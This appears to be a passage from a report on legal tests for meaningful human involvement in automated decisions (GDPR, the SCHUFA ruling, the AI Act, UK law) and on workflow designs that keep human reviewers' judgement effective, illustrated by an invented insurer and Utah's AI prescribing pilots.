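Courts and legislators have to decide when a person's involvement in a decision is real enough to count. The European Union's main rule is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions cover decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Stricter limits apply to decisions based on health data.

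Companies could easily avoid the rules on "solely" automated decisions if a single click by an employee were enough to make the rules inapplicable. To address this problem, guidelines that European data protection authorities revised in 2018 require oversight to be more than a "token gesture". The person doing it must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. The guidelines help to interpret the law but do not bind the courts.

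The EU's Court of Justice took a different approach in its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023. SCHUFA is a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score, and SCHUFA declined to explain the score in detail. It argued that it only supplied information and that the bank made the decision. The German court in the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan almost every time. The Court of Justice ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The judges reasoned that the law would otherwise leave a gap in which neither company had to explain the score, because the bank had not calculated it and SCHUFA had not made the decision.

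In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on claims by drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. Uber had closed several drivers' accounts after its software detected possible fraud. It said that members of a specialist team had investigated first, and a lower court had accepted this in 2021. The appeal court did not accept it, because Uber had not shown what qualifications or knowledge the employees had, and the employees had not spoken to the drivers. It concluded that their involvement was little more than symbolic. It also ordered Ola to give drivers information about the fraud scores and earnings profiles it used in automated decisions.

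The two Amsterdam courts disagreed about much the same review process, mostly because the appeal court wanted more proof. A company that relies on human involvement would be wise to keep records of what its reviewers read and whom they consulted.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 as part of a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. The digital rights group EDRi (2026) objects that the package would turn Article 22 from a prohibition with limited exceptions into something more permissive. A compromise draft among the member states appeared to remove the change, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The member states agreed on a negotiating position in October 2026, but White explains in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that talks on a final text have to wait until the European Parliament settles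 its own position. The existing Article 22 therefore remains in force as of December 2026.

### The AI Act and the British test

The EU's AI Act of 2024 is mostly about how companies design and run AI systems. Article 14 requires the makers of "high-risk" systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, and disregard or reverse it in any given case. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the article names. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

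None of these duties applies yet. They were due to begin for most high-risk uses in August 2026, but in July the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses listed in the Act, such as credit scoring and some kinds of insurance, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by separate safety laws, such as medical devices. The stated reason is delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities.

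It also weakens the Act's effect on existing workflows in two ways. Systems already on the market by the new date come under these duties only if their design later changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Employers no longer have to ensure that staff who use AI know enough about it, and only have to take measures to help them learn. The World Economic Forum essay on the oversight paradox had treated the original training duty as one of the Act's two ways of keeping oversight effective, and doubted that it would be enough.

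Under the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging whether involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, which means using software to evaluate a person's characteristics or behaviour. The provisions took effect in February 2026. The Act does not define how much involvement is enough, but it lets ministers specify kinds of cases in which involvement does or does not count as meaningful.

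The British law is stricter than the EU's about what counts as human involvement, at least on paper, but more permissive about decisions made without any. Organisations may generally make significant decisions automatically if they tell the people affected, let them respond and offer human intervention on request. Decisions that use health data remain restricted.

### The insurance reviewer under each test

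The invented insurer is American, so none of these laws would bind it at home. A 2024 California law allows only a licensed professional to refuse care as medically unnecessary, and requires that professional to consider the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. It is stricter than the laws in other states that require only review and approval.

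If the insurer also did business in Europe, the likely results would depend heavily on the reviewer's workload. None of the European rulings concerned insurance, so the table gives predictions.

| Test | Opens all 30 files | Opens 25 of 420 | Signs 1,680 from summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR guidelines | Passes | Passes for the 25 | Fails |
| SCHUFA | Unclear | Software probably decides | Software decides |
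| Amsterdam rulings | Passes with good records | Doubtful | Fails |
| AI Act, from December 2027 | Passes, if the Act applies | Unclear | Probably fails |
| UK test | Passes | Unclear | Fails |
| California | Passes | Passes for the 25 | Fails |

The middle column is awkward because these data protection rules apply to one decision at a time. On the same day, 25 patients get a decision from a doctor and 395 get one from software, and all the letters look alike. The insurer may know from its logs which decisions were automated, but the patients do not. A patient can ask under the GDPR, though few would think to when the letter has a doctor's name on it.

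The GDPR guidelines require the reviewer to be competent, but someone who was competent when hired may no longer be if years of approving have weakened their skill. The guidelines don't include a way for an insurer to check this, and a medical licence would not show it.

SCHUFA is hard to apply even to the careful reviewer. The German court inferred the score's influence from how regularly banks refused people with low scores. But even a perfect reviewer agrees with accurate software most of the time, so a court would have to look at how the reviewer reached each decision, as the Amsterdam court did. SCHUFA also concerned a score from an outside company. If the insurer bought its recommendations from a vendor, the vendor might count as having made the decision, but if the insurer ran its own software, the ordinary test under Article 22 would apply.

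The Amsterdam rulings leave open how much contact with the patient is necessary. The Uber drivers faced accusations of fraud and had an obvious interest in telling their side. An asthma patient may have just as much to add, because a short phone call would reveal the palpitations. Requiring a call to every patient before a refusal would make the quota impossible to meet, and no court has imposed such a requirement on health insurers in these cases.

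The main doubt about the AI Act is whether it covers this reviewer. Its list of high-risk uses includes assessing risk and setting prices for life and health insurance, which differs from deciding whether to pay for a visit. The list also includes deciding, on behalf of public authorities, whether people are eligible for essential public services, including healthcare. A public health insurer would probably fall under that item, while a private one might not. Even if the Act applies, Article 14 mainly binds the software's maker. The maker could provide a clear display, a full link to the file and a working Change button, and the insurer could still allow only 15 seconds per case. To prevent this, the insurer's duty to give the reviewer the necessary support would have to include enough time, and Article 26 does not mention minutes or quotas.

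The British test could deal with that directly, since a court or regulator might decide that 15 seconds is too short for anyone to be meaningfully involved in a medical decision. It is much less clear how they would judge a one-minute review, or a reviewer who read the whole file but only after seeing "Refuse" at the top of the screen. Such a reviewer has the authority, the training and all the data, but might have approved the visit if the software had recommended it. Time records and file logs would not show this, and the British Act does not expressly require the insurer to test for it.

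## Workflows that keep human judgement in use

A reviewer who reads the asthma patient's whole file after seeing "Refuse" may satisfy the law and still decide as the software suggested. To prevent this, an employer can change the order of the work, which cases reach a person, or what happens to people who disagree with the software. Mitchell and colleagues, who warned of approval fatigue, collected about twenty such changes from research on automation. They recommend using several together and call for studies to test them with AI agents.

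### Deciding before seeing the machine's answer

The reviewer reads the file and records a decision before seeing the software's recommendation, and may then revise the decision. This order is meant to prevent anchoring. The employer can also see from the record how often the reviewer changed a decision after seeing the recommendation, and in which direction.

In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos asked people to make meals healthier by swapping ingredients, with advice from an AI that was sometimes wrong. Some had to decide before seeing the advice, wait for it or ask for it. They followed wrong advice less often than people who saw the advice and an explanation straight away, but they tended to dislike the designs that worked best.

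Doctors did not benefit in the same way. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) gave 70 American physicians an hour to work on up to six written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. Physicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85%. Those who answered first scored 75%, then 82% after seeing the analysis and revising their answers. The difference between the two groups' final scores could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, physicians who saw the analysis first scored about 9 percentage points higher than those who answered first.

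The AI alone scored 87% in this trial, so anchoring on its answers mostly helped. Deciding before seeing the AI's answer should matter more when the AI is wrong, but it did not help in the heart-sound experiment either, where participants gave up correct answers after seeing the failing AI's. A first decision therefore gives little protection if the reviewer can drop it unnoticed.

The transcripts suggested that the AI also anchored on the physician's answer, even though Everett and colleagues had told it to analyse each case independently first. An employer can avoid this by having the software finish its analysis before it receives the reviewer's.

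Having physicians answer before they see the machine's output adds little time. Those who answered first took 688 seconds per case, compared with 631 for the others. For an insurer, the larger demand on time is reading the file, which takes the reviewer 12.5 minutes.

### Showing several options with their assumptions

If reviewers agree because the screen offers only one reasonable-looking choice, the software can present several, each with the assumption behind it. For the asthma patient, it might show:

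- Refuse, if two weeks on the inhaler was not a fair try.
- Approve a lung specialist, if the patient cannot tolerate the inhaler.
- Ask the family doctor about a heart specialist, if nobody has explained the palpitations.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest something similar for an agent's riskier actions, along with questions such as "what evidence would change your mind?"

The AI in Everett and colleagues' trial worked partly in this way. It offered five possible diagnoses, where the physicians had to name three, and listed where it agreed and disagreed with them. Physicians who had answered before seeing the AI's output then improved their diagnosis and next steps in 52 cases and made them worse in 12. The trial cannot separate the effect of a longer list from the effect of good advice.

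A longer list helps only if people choose well from it. In *First, do NOHARM* (2025), physicians consulted an AI about clinical cases and left many of its appropriate recommendations out of their answers. If they had added all of its recommendations to their own plans, they would have scored higher than either they or the AI did. Adding everything would be more harmful in a hospital, where each extra test costs money and may lead to a false alarm.

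The software still writes the list of options, so an insurer could satisfy this requirement with one sensible option and two absurd ones. Reviewers therefore need a way to add their own option, and the insurer should check how often they need to add one.

### Sending fewer cases to a person

Reviewers with a long queue have no time for any of this, so the employer can let software finish routine cases and send people only those where the software has low confidence or a mistake would be hard to undo. Mitchell and colleagues propose deciding in advance what an AI agent may do without approval, and letting it finish a whole unit of work before a person reviews the changes together.

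With 420 requests a day and 21 wrong recommendations, a reviewer who opens 30 files at random finds one or two errors. If the software can pick out 30 doubtful cases that contain ten of the errors, the reviewer finds ten by reading the same number of files.

The Swedish breast-screening trial is good evidence for this approach. Software scored each scan for risk, and the riskiest scans went to two radiologists and most of the others to one. Radiologists found more cancers with much less reading. Few other experiments have divided the work in advance, and Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, found only three among more than 100. On average, the combinations in those three did better than the person or the AI alone, but the gain could be due to chance.

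The main weakness is that software can be wrong while reporting high confidence. If it misses the palpitations, that omission won't cause it to mark the case as doubtful. An insurer therefore also has to sort cases by how much harm an error would do, and have people check a random sample of the rest.

### Utah's move from approval to sampling

On 5 October 2026, an AI system from Nolla Health began prescribing acne treatments in Utah without a doctor's visit. ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) describes three stages of oversight.

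| Stage | Patients | Physicians' role |
|---|---|---|
| 1, at least four weeks | First 100 | Two physicians independently approve every prescription before the patient gets it |
| 2, at least eight weeks | Up to 500 | A physician reviews every prescription after the AI has issued it |
| 3 | Later patients | A physician reviews a 10% sample each month, plus every case with an escalation or side effect |

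To reach the next stage, the company needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval. According to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, Nolla's clinicians take over when a patient needs anything other than a topical treatment or is not getting the desired results.

Physicians' attention sensibly goes first to the period when people know least about the system. The 95% target is less reassuring because the two physicians, though independent of each other, are approving a prescription the AI has already written, so some of their agreement may be automation bias. Having them prescribe for some patients before seeing the AI's choice would be a better test.

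The first 100 patients are also a small sample. If none of them suffers serious harm, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. That uncertainty may be acceptable for acne creams, whose serious side effects are rare, but not for riskier drugs. Sampling a fixed 10% of prescriptions has a similar problem. If the AI writes 200 prescriptions a month and 2% are wrong, a sample of 20 will contain no wrong prescription in about two months out of three.

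An earlier Utah pilot, in which an AI from the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions, has a similar plan. Physicians check the first 250 renewals in each drug class and then about 10% of later ones, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reports that physicians were still authorising every renewal after about three months. The office knew of no serious safety incidents but did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

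The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) records that 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter of concern in April. The letter urged the state to suspend the pilot, according to Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program*, but the state declined. Public Citizen's *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) objects that a renewal can require judgement about overdue laboratory work, new side effects or changes in the patient's condition.

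Checking a sample of prescriptions can show whether the system is bad enough to stop, but it does not help a patient whose wrong prescription is outside the sample. Having physicians approve every prescription is supposed to protect each patient. How much protection is lost by moving to sampling depends on the share of errors physicians were catching, which Utah would need to measure.

### Planting known errors

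Airport security measures whether screeners notice threats by using software to insert the image of a gun or a bomb into the X-ray of an ordinary bag, a method called threat image projection. The system reveals the test after the screener responds or fails to respond. Mitchell and colleagues propose planting errors in an AI agent's output in the same way, and giving reviewers a break, a different task or retraining when they miss too many.

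Planted errors also make errors more common, which may help people find the real ones. In *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks* (2007), Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found that short bursts of practice with many targets and full feedback helped people find rare targets afterwards. The practice made people more willing to report a target but no better at telling targets from other objects. An insurer that tried this might find its reviewers catching more errors but also changing more correct recommendations, so it has to measure both.

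Measuring one reviewer's detection rate takes many planted cases. A reviewer who catches 8 out of 20 has an observed rate of 40%, but the true rate could be from about 19% to 64%. If the reviewer catches 40 out of 100, the range narrows to about 30% to 50%. Reading 100 files takes about 21 hours, so an insurer can measure a team within weeks but an individual only over many months.

The planted errors also have to resemble real ones. Reviewers may learn to recognise invented files, so old cases in which an appeal succeeded would work better. Somebody must also make sure no planted refusal reaches a patient.

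Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this is workplace surveillance and that managers could use the results to rank people. Reviewers who expect to be ranked would probably concentrate on spotting the tests.

### Rotation and unaided practice

Reviewers need breaks when they are tired and practice without the machine when they are losing skill. In wartime research on radar operators, published as *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), Norman Mackworth found that people watching for rare signals missed more of them after the first half-hour. European aviation rules accordingly limit X-ray screeners to about 20 minutes of images at a time. An insurer could have its reviewers alternate reviewing with phone calls and appeals.

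Mitchell and colleagues recommend that people regularly do the underlying task without AI. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration similarly encouraged airlines to have pilots fly by hand when conditions allow. The colonoscopy studies do not show how much practice is enough, because none compared different amounts of unaided work.

Reviewing three files a day without the software would take an insurance reviewer about 38 minutes, or 9% of the working day. If the software is usually better than the reviewer, the patients in those cases could also get worse decisions. The insurer can prevent this by running the software in the background and having a colleague check any case where it disagrees with the reviewer before the letter goes out.

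### Making the overseer's job worth doing

Breaks and practice will achieve little if people find the work pointless. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked 12 people with grading experience to oversee an AI that had marked student tests. The participants had 20 minutes to check 82 answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer.

Most of them started to mark every answer themselves and compare their marks with the AI's. They soon found this inefficient and frustrating, and some felt useless or bored. One participant focused on answers with full marks and felt bad about only ever taking points away. Another looked for students the AI might have wrongly failed, and found this more satisfying.

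The participants then designed their own screens. They added ways to sort answers, for example by the AI's confidence, so that a person could start "where they need me most", as one put it. Two of the four groups left out the button for accepting or rejecting individual answers, because it tempted them to mark everything again, and included only a button to finish the task.

Faas and colleagues combined these ideas with a theory from organisational psychology according to which good work is stimulating, gives people mastery and autonomy, connects them with others and makes tolerable demands. From this they drew twelve points for designers to consider, such as showing overseers what their corrections changed. The points can conflict. For instance, a reviewer who feels closer to the patients may also feel more overwhelmed by the number of unread files.

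Nobody tested whether the new screens helped people find more errors, and the cases people enjoy checking may not be the ones with mistakes. Removing the Accept button is more honest, because nobody then appears to have approved answers they never read. But an insurer could not remove it where the law requires a person to approve each refusal.

### Protecting people who override

The Polish counsellors had to justify only their disagreements with the software, and the nurse Melissa Beebe believed she could face discipline for a wrong override. Employers can remove such pressures. Mitchell and colleagues recommend dropping output targets, rewarding careful oversight and choosing overseers who do not benefit from approving the machine's output.

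An insurer could also ask reviewers for written reasons in a random sample of all decisions, so that agreeing and disagreeing take equal effort. It would then discipline reviewers for failing to read the file or give a sensible reason, rather than for overrides that turned out to be wrong.

In the trial of the almost-blocking drug alert, doctors gave up some dangerous orders and some justified ones. Making overrides easier will therefore probably increase both good and bad overrides, so the insurer has to check what happened to the patients.

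### Whether the person should stay

All these changes are based on the assumption that a person should remain in the process. Vaccaro and colleagues gathered 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. They measured the differences as Hedges' g, roughly the number of standard deviations between two averages.

| Experiments | Combination compared with the better of the two alone |
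|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| Choosing between set options | −0.27 |
| Creating content | +0.19 (could be chance) |
| Person better than AI | +0.46 |
| AI better than person | −0.54 |

Combinations of people and AI outperformed people working alone by 0.64. But on average, an employer interested only in performance would have done better to use either the person or the AI alone, whichever performed better.

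In the same series of experiments, for example, people detecting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. In classifying pictures of birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI again 73% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

AI has overtaken people on many more tasks since these experiments were run, which makes the last row of the table more relevant. But a person made the final decision in more than 95% of the combinations, so we can learn little from the results about other ways of dividing the work.

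The participants also had little chance to learn. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed the same research and found that only 10 of the 74 papers included conditions in which participants were told the right answers. When participants got this feedback and the AI explained its advice, human and AI together tended to beat the better of the two alone (+0.30, which could be chance). With explanations but no feedback, they clearly did worse (−0.31). None of the experiments varied feedback at random, so other differences between them might explain the gap. Still, it is a reason to tell insurance reviewers what happened to the patients whose cases they reviewed before concluding that the reviewers cannot help.

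Later medical research mostly agrees with Vaccaro and colleagues. In 2025, Liu and colleagues reviewed 52 studies of clinicians working with AI. According to the summary in *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment*, AI generally improved clinicians' performance, but teams outperformed both the clinician alone and the AI alone less often than expected. Teams did better when clinicians considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when one handed the case to the other. *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"* found that clinicians with AI did better than clinicians alone but worse than the AI alone in all six clinical settings it examined, which covered 8,723 judgements.

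Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) describes an argument that the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors made in the medical journal *JAMA* in August 2026. They say AI already does better than physicians at several tasks, including diagnosis. When AI is consistently better, they argue, adding a person who can correct it makes the results worse, because people distrust and override good advice and also lose skill. They conclude that autonomous AI could be ready for some, perhaps many, kinds of clinical work by 2030, and that physicians who oversee it may harm patients.

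Emanuel and colleagues concede that most of their evidence comes from simulated cases. Two of them have financial interests in medical AI. Neal Khosla runs the health company Curai, and Vinod Khosla has invested in Curai and OpenAI.

The physician Robert Wachter agrees that doctors may sometimes get in the way when someone has already collected the facts of a case, but in *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (2026) he objects that the argument neglects what physicians do besides diagnosing and choosing treatments. He had also cited an Oxford study in which laypeople using AI diagnosed cases much worse than the AI did from written descriptions.

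Emanuel and Abe Baker-Butler replied that the laypeople in that study were describing someone else's symptoms. They cited research by Zeltzer on 461 real visits, in which an AI questioned patients online and recommended treatment. Physicians then saw the patients with access to the AI's recommendations, but made worse recommendations than the AI had. This seriously challenges the view that AI does well only on tidy cases. It is weaker evidence about oversight, because the physicians may not have read the AI's recommendations.

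### Replies to the case for removal

A system that is better on average can still fail badly on rare occasions. After a faulty update, an insurer's software might start refusing every patient who stopped an inhaler early. People who approve cases one at a time may not notice, as in the heart-sound experiment, but someone who tracks how many asthma requests the software refuses each week would see the jump without reading any files.

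Patients also need someone they can object to. In Utah's renewal pilot, patients and pharmacists can ask for a human review. The need to object is a reason to have people handle appeals, but not to have them approve every decision beforehand.

Relying on one system everywhere creates a further problem. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) that decisions can get worse overall when several firms adopt the same algorithm, even if it is more accurate than their own methods. Suppose human reviewers wrongly refuse 10% of valid requests and the software only 5%. If a second person decides each appeal and the two reviewers' mistakes are independent, both will refuse 1% of valid requests. If the same software decides both the request and the appeal, it will repeat its mistakes and still refuse 5%. The advantage of a second human reviewer depends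 on their independence, which they may lose if they see the software's answer first.

Medical decisions also depend on more than accuracy. UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026) reports an argument by the physicians Parsons and Rodman that AI, however accurate it becomes, cannot take over weighing a patient's circumstances, accepting risk and being responsible for the outcome. One patient may accept a small risk of missing a heart condition to avoid more tests while another may not, and no diagnostic score shows which choice is right. But the patient and the family doctor are better placed to make that choice than an insurance reviewer who has never met either of them.

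Owens (2026) reports in *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* that the American Medical Association also insists that doctors remain central to care. Its members have an obvious interest in that conclusion, as the Khoslas do in theirs. Research on patients' health could help settle the dispute, but *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies, found that most of them measured short-term task performance.

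These replies make a good case for people who hear appeals, monitor the system and talk to patients, but a much weaker one for a reviewer who approves hundreds of recommendations a day. That reviewer should have to show that the review improves the decisions.

### The insurance reviewer's job, redesigned

The invented insurer has 420 requests a day and one reviewer, a doctor, who spends a minute on each. Suppose its software recommends 360 approvals and 60 refusals, and that 12 of the refusals and 9 of the approvals are wrong. In the new workflow, people read these files:

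| Files | Number a day | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| All proposed refusals | 60 | A wrong refusal may leave a patient untreated |
| Approvals the software marks as doubtful | 20 | These are likely to contain more errors |
| A random sample of the other approvals | 10 | The software may be confidently wrong |
| Planted cases with known answers | 2 | The insurer learns how many errors reviewers catch |

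The software approves the other 330 requests by itself. Some of those approvals will be wrong, but these errors mostly cost the insurer money, and the patients get their visits sooner.

Reviewers write a short answer to on-screen questions about what the patient needs and whether the policy covers it before they see the software's recommendation. Proposed approvals and refusals arrive mixed together, so receiving a file doesn't reveal the recommendation, although reviewers will soon work out that most files are proposed refusals. Because they decide every case unaided, they need no separate practice at doing so.

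If the reviewer and the software agree, the decision stands. If they disagree, a second reviewer reads the file without seeing either answer and settles the case. This rule prevents the first reviewer from dropping a correct answer after seeing the software's, and it prevents one person's mistaken override from taking effect without a second review.

A reviewer who opens the asthma patient's file now finds the palpitations before learning that the software would refuse the visit. The reviewer rings the family doctor, who had not considered a heart problem, and recommends approving a referral to a heart specialist. The second reviewer agrees. The team then adds an exception to the criteria for patients who cannot tolerate the inhaler, since people who find faults in the criteria should be able to correct them.

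Reading 92 files a day takes about 19 hours, and a second reading of perhaps 20 takes another four. The insurer therefore needs four reviewers, which leaves each more than an hour for phone calls, appeals and breaks. Reading all 420 files would take 12 or 13 reviewers.

The team corrects about 16 of the 21 errors a day if careful reading finds every error, as in the earlier example, and four of the wrong approvals are among the doubtful ones. The single reviewer corrected one or two. If the team finds only half the errors it reads, it corrects eight. At $90 an hour, the three extra doctors cost $1,890 a day, or about $130 for each additional error corrected in the better case.

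That is a small sum compared with the harm of an untreated heart condition. But most of these corrections make the insurer pay for visits it would otherwise have refused, so it may not choose this workflow unless regulators or customers demand it. The workflow also makes refusals more expensive, since a doctor's reading alone costs about $19 per file. The insurer would therefore have less reason to refuse small claims in bulk.

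Managers see the team's results on planted cases but not each person's. Two planted cases a day add up to about 40 a month, which is enough for a rough estimate of the team's performance but far too few to rank four people. Nobody has a daily target, and every reviewer learns which refusals patients later overturned on appeal.

After six months, the insurer could ask independent doctors to judge a sample of the disagreements without knowing who gave which answer. If the software was usually right about one kind of request, the insurer could let it decide those requests and have reviewers check a sample, as in Utah's third stage. The law might still require a doctor for refusals, and patients would keep the right to appeal to one. If the reviewers were usually right, the insurer would have good reason to send them more requests of that kind, including some that the software now approves alone.
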